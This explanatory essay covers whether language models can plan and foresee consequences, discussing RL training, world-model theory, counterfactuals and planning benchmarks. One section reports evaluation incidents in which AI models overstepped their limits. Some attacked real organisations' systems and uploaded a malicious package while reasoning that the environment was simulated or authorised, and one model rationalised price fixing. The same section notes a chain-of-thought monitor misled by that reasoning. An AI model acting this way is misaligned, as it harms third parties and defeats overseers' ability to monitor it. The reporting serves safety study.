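The odds of a long answer double every round. If 1 percent of answers are long at the start, the odds rise from 1:99 to 64:99 after six rounds, so about 39 percent of answers are long. Once more than a third of answers are long, a model that always chooses its most likely token writes out the whole calculation and gets every answer right.

The one-third threshold comes from the choice between stopping and continuing after the first token. Every long answer starts with the first bit, and half the short answers happen to equal that bit. Continuing is therefore more likely than stopping when p is greater than (1 − p)/2.

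In these experiments, the network learns the calculation through next-token prediction and learns to use it through reinforcement learning. On the 50-bit task, with the working included in a quarter of the texts, a transformer was still guessing after about ten million training examples but became accurate soon after reinforcement learning began. On multiplication, where a guess is almost never right, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from near zero to 100 percent in some settings. However, when the numbers had seven digits and only 10 percent of the texts included the working, the network never learned the long calculation during pretraining, and reinforcement learning couldn't make up for that.

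### Joining two journeys

In those experiments, at least some of the texts contained the whole method. A planner may instead have to join pieces that never appear together. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether next-token training teaches this, using routes through a fixed network of nodes. Each training text gave a start, a goal and a valid route, and the model was tested on connecting new pairs of nodes.

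The correct next node k must be linked from the current node, and the goal must be reachable from k. Wang and colleagues proved that a simple transformer can store both kinds of information for every node. But if no training route to a goal includes k after its starting node, the transformer doesn't learn that the goal is reachable from k.

Suppose the training texts contain a journey from Paris through Lille to Calais, another from Calais through Dover to London, and a road from Paris to Lyon. None of the texts shows Lille on a route to London, so when someone asks for a route from Paris to London, training has not made the network more likely to choose Lille than Lyon. Joining the two journeys would give the answer, but the next-token loss doesn't require the network to join them.

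The proof covers a simplified one-layer network, but transformers with up to six layers also did much worse on most routes that required joining several training routes. These networks had to write the route directly, without first exploring possible routes in a chain of thought, so the result doesn't show that a reasoning model would fail.

A follow-up paper, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), proves that a basic policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise, is the same as next-token training on the valid routes the model itself produces. The advantage of reinforcement learning comes from exploration. If the model happens to try Paris, Lille, Calais, Dover, London, that route becomes training data, and the model learns that Lille leads to London. In the paper's experiments, reinforcement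 learning improved accuracy on new pairs, while further training on the original routes reduced it.

The policy gradient also made the model's routes less varied. Even after the model solved every training pair, further training favoured some valid routes over others until the model produced only one for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs then fell. This loss of variety may help explain why pass@256 fell in Yue and colleagues' experiments. A penalty for moving away from the base model preserved variety but limited accuracy, and it can suppress a good step to which the base model assigns a low probability.

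Q-learning, an older method, instead uses the ordinary Bellman equation, which estimates the value of each possible step as its immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation.

Once the model learns that going from Dover to London is valuable, it learns to value the step from Calais to Dover, and then the step from Lille to Calais. It can therefore join the two journeys without first completing the whole route by chance. Wang and colleagues got better results on new pairs with Q-learning than with the policy gradient, and the model kept several valid routes. But this worked only when they rewarded reaching the goal and penalised each use of a road that didn't exist. When they rewarded only complete valid routes, accuracy fell almost to zero. The experiments used a one-layer network, and developers rarely train language models with Q-learning.

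### When no reward is available

Whether the base model must already be able to produce correct plans depends on how detailed the reward is. If only complete success is rewarded, the model must sometimes succeed during training. In a run as large as R1-Zero's, a plan with a one-in-a-million chance per answer would appear about five times, but one with a one-in-a-billion chance almost certainly wouldn't appear. With partial credit, training can start from useful parts of a plan. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another option, which is to add a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems slightly too hard for the model, then continue reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

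Partial credit can encourage bad plans if it covers only the stated goal. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses a reward that guards against this. A program earns credit for each new requirement it meets but scores zero if it breaks anything that worked before. In the delivery example, a plan that discards the other customer's parcel would score zero only if someone had written a test that detects the loss.

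For many open-ended tasks, nobody can write a reliable test. DeepSeek gives writing as an example and warns that when a neural network scores the answers, the model being trained can learn to exploit the scorer. When training R1, the company used rewards based on people's preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to this kind of exploitation.

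Training on checkable problems might still improve planning on other tasks, since checking one's work is useful in many of them. R1's development gives little sign of this, though the evidence is only indirect because it doesn't include a test of planning. After a stage of reinforcement learning focused on reasoning, AIME accuracy rose from 59 to 74 percent, but the score on ArenaHard, which measures how well answers suit users' preferences, fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

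Silver and Sutton propose using real outcomes as rewards, but these can take years to arrive. A delivery company could reward its dispatcher's model sooner for a customer's satisfaction this week, but the model might learn to offer refunds the company can't afford.

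## Can language models predict the consequences of actions?

A model that gives out refunds its company can't afford may have failed to predict the losses, or it may have predicted them but given them no weight because its reward covered only this week. LeCun's objection to language models concerns the first problem, and his example is a model's advice to walk to the car wash. According to 鉅亨網, he regards this advice as a sign that the models repeat patterns from text and have no internal model of physical cause and effect, rather than as an ordinary hallucination.

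### Walk or drive?

In Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the car wash was 50 metres away. On a single attempt, 42 models chose walking and 11, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, correctly chose driving. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5 percent chose driving.

*The Carwash Test, Part II*, a May 2026 retest by chorrocks, reports 11 clear passes and 21 failures in 51 runs, with the rest in between. When they had to answer without thinking first, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word.

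*The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres to find the cause. Someone who imagined the errand would choose driving at every distance, because the car has to be at the car wash. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, with average odds between 9 to 1 and about a million to 1. They switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, while changes to the stated goal had small and inconsistent effects. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias, meaning that the models give more weight to the distance, which the question states, than to the need to bring the car, which it leaves unstated.

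The models have learned that a car wash needs a car, but whether they use this fact depends on the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. With no added instructions or details, it never chose driving. Details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30 percent. An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised it to 85 percent, although it added no facts about cars. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with that instruction alone, but in at most 30 percent of runs when the instruction was part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in products.

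These results fit LeCun's description of the mistake better than his explanation of it. The models answered from a familiar association between short distances and walking. But a model that hadn't learned what happens at a car wash couldn't have corrected itself just by stating the task, so the models had learned the relevant facts and often failed to use them. The question has also become famous, so newer models may have been trained on the answer, and a correct answer now is weak evidence of foresight.

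### Watching an action and taking one

A more formal objection concerns what a model can learn from records of other people's actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box. The training records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

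Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that someone opens. A model that has learned the records perfectly expects the expert to open each box half the time. When it sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

This is correct, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

Now suppose the model has to choose. It imitates the expert by opening each box half the time, which amounts to guessing. If it opens box 1 and then predicts the result as usual, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is there, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion, because the model treats its own guess as evidence from someone who knew where the prize was.

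The correct calculation distinguishes seeing an action from taking it. Ortega and colleagues write a chosen action as do(a) and leave out the term for how likely the expert was to choose it:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2.

Someone else's action can be evidence about its causes as well as its effects, but a guesser learns nothing from their own guess about what was already in the box. A model could make the same mistake when imitating the drivers who leave Paris without the package only when a second truck is coming for it. If the model left without the package, it might infer from its own departure that the second truck was on its way.

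Contrary evidence doesn't always correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues also describe a choice among five gambling machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert picks the best machine only 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. That result should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any one of the others, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the imitator also counts its own choice as the expert's, the odds rise sixfold (0.6/0.1). Together, these updates double the odds, so the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 each time it loses. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, two such imitators spent most of their time on a wrong machine. Three others, which treated their choices as interventions, all ended up playing mostly the best one.

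Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching. The model acts during training, and the expert then says which action it would have taken in the same position. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the expert's choice, but the model's own action stays in its input, so the model learns how to continue after choices it made without the information the expert has.

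It requires an expert who is available during training. A recording isn't enough, because if the recorded expert opened box 1 and the model opens box 2, the recording doesn't show what happens next. Ortega and colleagues considered learning to act from recordings alone an open problem.

The delusion disappears when the model's input includes what the expert knew. If each record began with "the prize is in box 1", imitation would work. How much the objection matters for language models therefore depends on how often people act on knowledge they leave out of the text. Reinforcement learning should also reduce the problem, because a model trained on the results of its own guesses finds the prize only half the time.

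### Learning to experiment by reading

A record may show a model how people find answers, even if it can't show the answer in a new situation. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a small network that learned only by imitating an expert. Each problem had five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links among them. The expert changed each variable in turn, observed what happened to the others, and then used what it had learned to make one variable as large as possible.

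D never affected E in the training problems, even indirectly, but it had a strong effect on E in the test problems, and the network had to discover this from its own experiments. It scored close to the best possible. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever change had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. In a version with ten variables, the network also learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination in training.

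Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. It had to work out which property of some objects earned a reward by changing the objects and observing the results. In the prompt's four worked examples, the relevant property was always one of two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then handle problems in which the relevant property was a third one, such as texture, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

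Explanations also helped where the data alone were ambiguous. When every rewarded object had a unique colour, shape and texture, the rewards didn't show which property mattered. Networks that had also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape. Text often includes such explanations. A scientific paper reports what the researchers changed, what happened and why they think it happened, so a model trained on the paper can learn from the results of an experiment.

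Lampinen and colleagues' results are compatible with Ortega's objection. In the five-variable task, the expert learns about the links from experiments that appear in the record, so its choices don't depend on hidden knowledge. Similarly, if the expert in the box problem looked inside before choosing, a model that copied this behavior would find the prize.

This also answers part of Sutton's complaint that a model trained on a dispatcher's log can't discover a faster road that nobody has tried. If the log shows dispatchers testing new roads and comparing times, a model could learn to do the same with the coast road, though it would still need a way to make the trip. Lampinen and colleagues found that their network needed to intervene during the test, not just watch. Their problems were also small, with few possible experiments. The researchers expect systems that learn by acting to develop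 more robust strategies.

### Does a capable agent need a world model?

So far the argument has been about what training can teach. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from the finished agent and prove that if it can reach a wide enough range of goals, its choices must encode a predictive model of its environment. The proof applies to any agent that meets its conditions, however it learned:

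- The environment has a finite number of states, and its transition probabilities don't change over time.
- Every state is reachable from every other.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- On goals with up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

The proof gives the agent goals that work like bets. Suppose a ferry is on time with probability 0.7. With its first action, the agent must bet either that at most k of the next 100 crossings will be on time or that more than k will be. A capable agent picks the likelier option, so it chooses "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches about 70. Someone who sees only these choices can therefore estimate that about 70 percent of crossings are on time.

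If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With P = 0.7, goals of up to 101 steps and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible agent must encode the probability about as accurately if its goals have up to 1,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action does not need to encode any of these probabilities.

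In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the transition probabilities could be recovered with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, although random choices make the recovered model less accurate.

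If a language model can reach such a range of goals in some environment, it must have a predictive model of that environment, contrary to LeCun's claim. The theorem doesn't establish that any language model can do this. Richens and colleagues also point out that it shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The conditions also leave out much of what matters for avoiding harm. If an accident follows an action once in 1,000 times, the permitted error with 101 steps and a δ of 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability of the accident, so a very capable agent could treat the accident as impossible. The conditions also require that every state be reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible mistakes.

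### Naming the possible actions

Benchmarks offer a more direct test of whether a language model can predict what actions do. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) breaks planning down into the questions a planner has to answer, such as which actions are possible in a given state. In the delivery example, a model should identify "unload" as impossible while the package is still in the depot. The answers are open-ended, so the researchers wrote programs to check them.

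With a few exceptions, every model scored below 65 percent, and no model was best on every task. Kokel and colleagues particularly criticized the models' ability to list the possible actions. A planner that can't do this may never consider the right action or may rely on one that will fail.

The scores are evidence against relying on these models to simulate arbitrary planning problems described in text. They don't show that training on text causes the limit, because Schultz and colleagues' board-game model learned from text records alone to predict chess positions almost perfectly. That model was trained on many examples of a single set of rules, whereas a general model has to apply rules it may first encounter in the prompt. The benchmark also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

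### What would have happened otherwise

After a failure, an agent may want to know whether a different action would have worked. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes such a counterfactual as a question about one particular episode, with everything except the decision held fixed. This differs from asking what the action usually does.

In November 2026, *Counterfactual World Models*, by Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku, proved that ordinary records alone can't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. To illustrate the argument, suppose trucks arrive up to 60 minutes late on both the motorway and the coast road, with every delay equally likely on each. In one possible world, bad weather slows both roads equally, so a truck that was 50 minutes late on the motorway would also have been 50 minutes late on the coast road. In another, traffic that leaves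 one road fills the other, and the truck would have been only 10 minutes late.

Each truck takes one road, so no record shows which delays on the two roads occur together, and the records look the same in both worlds. More data won't help, and neither will a larger network or one that represents uncertainty perfectly.

Balestriero, LeCun and Varaku fill the gap with an assumption about physics. If the action and the hidden disturbance push on the system separately, changing the action changes the result by about the same amount whatever the disturbance was. An agent can then estimate the alternative as

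ẑ(a′) = z + μ(a′) − μ(a),

where z is the observed result of action a, and μ is the world model's usual prediction for each action from the same starting state. Suppose a model expects a boat that heads north to end up 10 metres north, but a hidden current also carries it 3 metres east. If the model's prediction for heading east is 10 metres east, the formula gives 13 metres east for that alternative, because the same current would have been pushing the boat.

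The estimate is exact when the two effects add together. When they interact through forces that change smoothly, the error shrinks quickly as the time between action and result gets shorter, and the researchers prove that no method with the same information can guarantee that it shrinks faster.

They tested the method on JEPA world models in simulations of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a container of liquid. Without the correction, the models' predictions explained 38 to 46 percent of the variation in what would have happened, compared with 86 to 96 percent with it. A perfect simulator that wasn't given the outcome explained only about half, because it couldn't determine which disturbance had occurred.

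The researchers also asked which action would have reached a goal in the event that had just happened. Across the environments, the corrected models found it in 35 to 69 percent of events, compared with 9 to 25 percent without the correction and 14 to 23 percent for the perfect simulator. The correction helped much less with later actions if the disturbance changed at every step.

The correction failed when the disturbance multiplied the action instead of adding to it. For example, if a worn motor delivers only part of each command, larger commands lose more. In one such test, the correction lowered the share of variation explained from about 41 percent to 11 percent or less. It also failed for collisions, where a small difference decides whether a robot touches a block.

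The limit on learning counterfactuals from records therefore applies as much to the kind of world model LeCun favours as to language models. Text may have an advantage if it describes the mechanism, such as storms slowing both roads. Programmers can also rerun a program with one line changed and see both outcomes, which may be one reason language models learn the effects of actions more easily in code than in the physical world.

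The proof also doesn't show that a system can't plan. Before a trip, a dispatcher needs to know how each road usually performs. A system can learn this from records if they cover both roads and no hidden factor influenced which road was chosen. After the trip, the dispatcher needs counterfactuals to judge whether the driver chose badly or was unlucky.

### Foreseeing harm and acting anyway

A model can predict a bad result and still cause it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic initially thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

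In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised that explanation. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. It repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed the same tool outputs to other copies of the model without the earlier history, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could evidently recognise a real system from these outputs, but did so poorly while pursuing the task.

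Anthropic also reran the incident from various points with clearer evidence that the environment was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points in the original run, it had responded to signs that the environment was real by noting that its next step would work either way.

Predicting more harm did not make the model more cautious, which suggests that a lack of foresight was not the whole problem. In terms of LeCun's planning loop, the predicted state changed, but the penalty attached to it was too small to affect the decision. In a milder example, Claude Fable 5 rationalised fixing prices in a business test after describing the practice as unethical.

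The other incidents had different causes. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, which suggests that the false belief had mattered. But in most reruns it carried on, so it may have stopped by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the test allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, but it almost never looked for such evidence itself.

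These interpretations rely partly on what the models wrote, and Anthropic says it drew overly strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Weak evidence from its internal activity suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state.

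Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on, and more alignment training reduced it. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took the action only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so the figures may not predict what they would do in a real system.

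More accurate predictions would have helped the research model more than they would have helped Mythos 5, which also gave too little weight to harm. LeCun proposes rejecting any plan that breaks a fixed safety limit, which directly addresses that weakness. But a rule against attacking real systems works only if the agent correctly judges which systems are real, and Mythos 5's judgement was worst while it was trying to finish its task. Its reasoning also misled one of the monitors that Anthropic tested on the incident. That monitor read the chain of thought and accepted that the environment was simulated.

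## Do models plan in unfamiliar problems?

Anthropic tested its explanations by changing a model's input and rerunning the incident. Researchers who doubt that language models plan use a similar method. They rename everything in a planning problem, keep its structure the same and check whether the model can still solve it. A model that recalls plans from its training text should do much worse, because that text contains nothing about the new names.

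Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023) built *PlanBench*, a set of such tests. They argued that most claims about planning by language models rested on common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving what it knows about the world.

### The same blocks under other names

Planning researchers usually write problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file defines the actions, each with its preconditions and effects, and the relations that can hold between objects. A separate task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

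In the Blocksworld domain, a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, moving one block at a time. In PDDL, the action of putting one block on another can look like this:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

Here ?x and ?y stand for any two blocks. The hand must be holding x, and y must have nothing on top of it. Afterwards x is on y, the hand is empty, and y is no longer clear. An obfuscated version of the same action replaces every meaningful name with a random string:

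```
(:action k7qd
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (m2vx ?x) (r9ta ?y))
  :effect (and (w4he ?x ?y) (r9ta ?x) (b6zn)
               (not (m2vx ?x)) (not (r9ta ?y))))
```

Suppose a blue block is on an orange one, and the goal is to reverse them. The solution has the same four steps in both versions:

| Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|
| unstack blue orange | p8lw e3jf t0mb |
| put-down blue | h5sc e3jf |
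| pick-up orange | y1gu t0mb |
| stack orange blue | k7qd t0mb e3jf |

A conventional planner solves both equally easily, because it only checks which conditions hold and what each action changes. Another version in PlanBench uses misleading words instead of random strings, so "pick up" might become "attack".

### From GPT-4 to o1

PlanBench accepts any plan that works, even an inefficient one. In one example, GPT-4 needlessly moved a red block off a blue one and reached the goal in six actions instead of four.

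GPT-4 usually failed, though. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that it solved about 35 percent of 600 block-stacking problems with three to five blocks, but only one of the 600 when the names were misleading. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the best model without reasoning training, solved 62.6 percent of the ordinary problems and five of the renamed ones.

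In another test, GPT-4 received a key for translating the misleading names back into ordinary ones. It could have scored about 35 percent by translating the names and then solving the ordinary problem, but it scored only 10 percent. Not knowing what the names stood for therefore doesn't fully explain its failure.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did far better on the sceptics' test a week after its release in September 2024. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary problems, 52.8 percent of those with misleading names and 37.3 percent of those with random strings. The random-string problems were written in PDDL instead of English, so the format may account for some of the difference between the last two scores. o1-preview depended heavily on familiar names, but a system that only recalled plans about blocks wouldn't have solved more than half of the problems with misleading names.

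o1-preview still failed most larger problems, solving 24 percent of 110 ordinary problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. It was also poor at recognising impossible goals. When Valmeekam and colleagues altered 100 problems so that no plan could succeed, o1-preview identified 27 as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54. A dispatcher whose truck has fuel for only one crossing needs to know when the package can no longer reach London, and wouldn't get that warning from a model that produces a plan anyway.

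Kambhampati and his co-authors had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, but they thought OpenAI had trained o1 to be an approximate reasoner. They still argued that accuracy was not enough. The model's plans were not guaranteed to be correct, and running it cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. The planner Fast Downward solved every problem in about a quarter of a second on a personal computer.

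### Against the best classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much harder comparison in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the International Planning Competition, which reduced the risk that a model had seen the solutions. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The program VAL then checked its plan.

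The three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The best, Scorpion Maidu, had won a track of the 2023 competition. The table shows how many of the 45 tasks each system solved. Renaming doesn't affect Scorpion Maidu, so it has only one column.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
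| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

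The other planners solved 227 and 204 tasks. Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show it is the better planner, since each model had only one attempt. Gemini's Transport score rose by four when the names were meaningless, which suggests that differences of a few tasks can be due to chance. But a language model without tools can now match programs that researchers have refined for decades, at least when any valid plan is acceptable. Classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

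The older models did much worse. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a long chain of thought first, solved 20 of the ordinary tasks and none of the renamed ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 157 ordinary tasks and 93 renamed ones. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, although the two models also differ in other ways.

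The domains where the models won also suggest how they plan. In Spanner, a worker collects spanners on the way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts there. Picking up every spanner solves every task, whereas a search program that doesn't discover this rule can waste time on useless combinations. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which takes at most four actions per block and requires no search. A model that finds such a rule has still worked out how to reach the goal, but a plan of several hundred steps then involves far fewer decisions than its length suggests.

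Such rules help less in Sokoban, where a box in a corner can never be moved out because the player can only push boxes. Gemini solved 15 of these tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The largest gap was in Rovers, where several vehicles have to collect samples, take pictures and send back data. Gemini solved 16 tasks, and the planner LAMA solved 34.

In Miconic, by contrast, a lift that carries one passenger at a time eventually delivers everyone, and all three planners solved every task. Some tasks have hundreds of passengers, so Gemini's nine failures probably came from writing out very long plans, much like the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. However, GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps.

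The complaint about inefficiency still applies. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and solved some tasks in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the model uses orders of magnitude more energy. For a company with a well-defined delivery problem, a conventional planner is still the sensible choice.

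### Recognising a puzzle without its names

Renaming removes the associations of words such as "truck" and "load" and prevents a model from copying a plan it has read, but the problem keeps its structure, which a model may also remember. In its visible reasoning, Gemini consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport despite the random names, for example by identifying a grid with objects to push as Sokoban. It never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

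Gemini's total fell by seven tasks in the four domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and by the same number in the other four, from 141 to 134. If recognition explained its success, its score should have held up much better in the domains it recognised. The comparison isn't perfect, because the groups differ in difficulty and a model can use a familiar strategy without naming the puzzle. Still, a model that recognises Sokoban has to work out how to solve each new grid.

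Renaming also makes a problem harder for reasons unrelated to recalling plans. A person given a page of rules about "m2vx" and "r9ta" would have to keep looking up what they mean, and would make more mistakes than with "holding" and "clear". Gemini wrote many more reasoning tokens for the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. GPT-5 could have lost a quarter of its score because it relied on memorised plans, because the strings were harder to keep track of, or both. A high score on renamed problems is therefore stronger evidence that a model can plan than a low score is that it can't.

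### Adding one sentence

Renamed problems have the same solutions as the originals. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) changed the problems themselves by adding a one-sentence requirement, in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. They used sets of 100 problems from Blocksworld and CoinCollector, a game in which the player searches a house for a coin.

In one example, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one. This normally takes four actions, but it takes six if the model must also move the yellow block immediately after the red one. If no stack may ever contain more than one block, there is no solution. A dispatcher who tells a model not to unload anyone else's parcel adds the same kind of requirement.

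The added sentence lowered scores in every comparison and often halved them. Even the strongest model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, did around 30 percent worse. The other models were Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-32B and several versions of DeepSeek. The study didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5, so its results don't contradict those of Corrêa and colleagues, and it is unclear how much the scores of the strongest models of late 2026 would fall.

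With 50 blocks, the constraints cut the scores of the better DeepSeek models by more than half. When the models wrote the plans themselves, meaningless names alone sharply lowered their scores. When they wrote PDDL for a planner instead, they handled the meaningless names well, but adding constraints cut their scores by two-thirds or more, and the planner couldn't correct requirements that the models misstated.

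Huang and colleagues see the results as evidence that familiar benchmarks overestimate planning ability. They are probably right, but part of the decline may have other causes. Some constraints require a longer solution or make the problem impossible, and the study doesn't report how much harder they make it for a conventional planner given a correct description. Other constraints contradict the original text. One says that all three blocks are on the table, although the original text puts the red block on the blue one. A model that fails here may have planned correctly from the wrong starting position. Constraints that leave the solution's length unchanged and contradict nothing would be a fairer test.

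### Games without instructions

Every PDDL problem specifies what the actions do and what counts as success. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, leaves out both. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and the permitted actions, but no rules, list of objects or stated goal. The player has to experiment to find out what the actions do, infer how to win and then plan how to complete the level. ARC Prize (2026) keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them.

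People with no instructions solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Ten people played each game for the first time, and the second-best performance became the human baseline. A model's score for a level it completes is

score = (human actions / model actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. If the baseline player needs 10 moves and the model needs 100, the model scores 1 percent. This makes it hard to succeed by trying everything. It also makes intermediate scores ambiguous, because a model could score 64 percent by completing every level with a quarter more moves than the baseline player, or by matching that player on some levels and failing the rest.

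When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 245 of the 360 PDDL tasks, scored 0.37 percent. It could find long plans when given the rules but did very poorly when it had to discover them, so success in classical planning is weak evidence that a model can plan in unfamiliar problems.

Scores then rose quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning between moves. The model used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels.

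The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, makes a large difference to the model's score. The standard harness lets a model keep notes from one move to the next, while a provider's adapter also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The table combines standard scores from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, with those on ARC Prize's own results page.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Score on the results page (%) |
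|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning deleted after each action and 38.3 percent when OpenAI kept it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them, but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. Allowing the model to keep its reasoning seems reasonable, since a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly.

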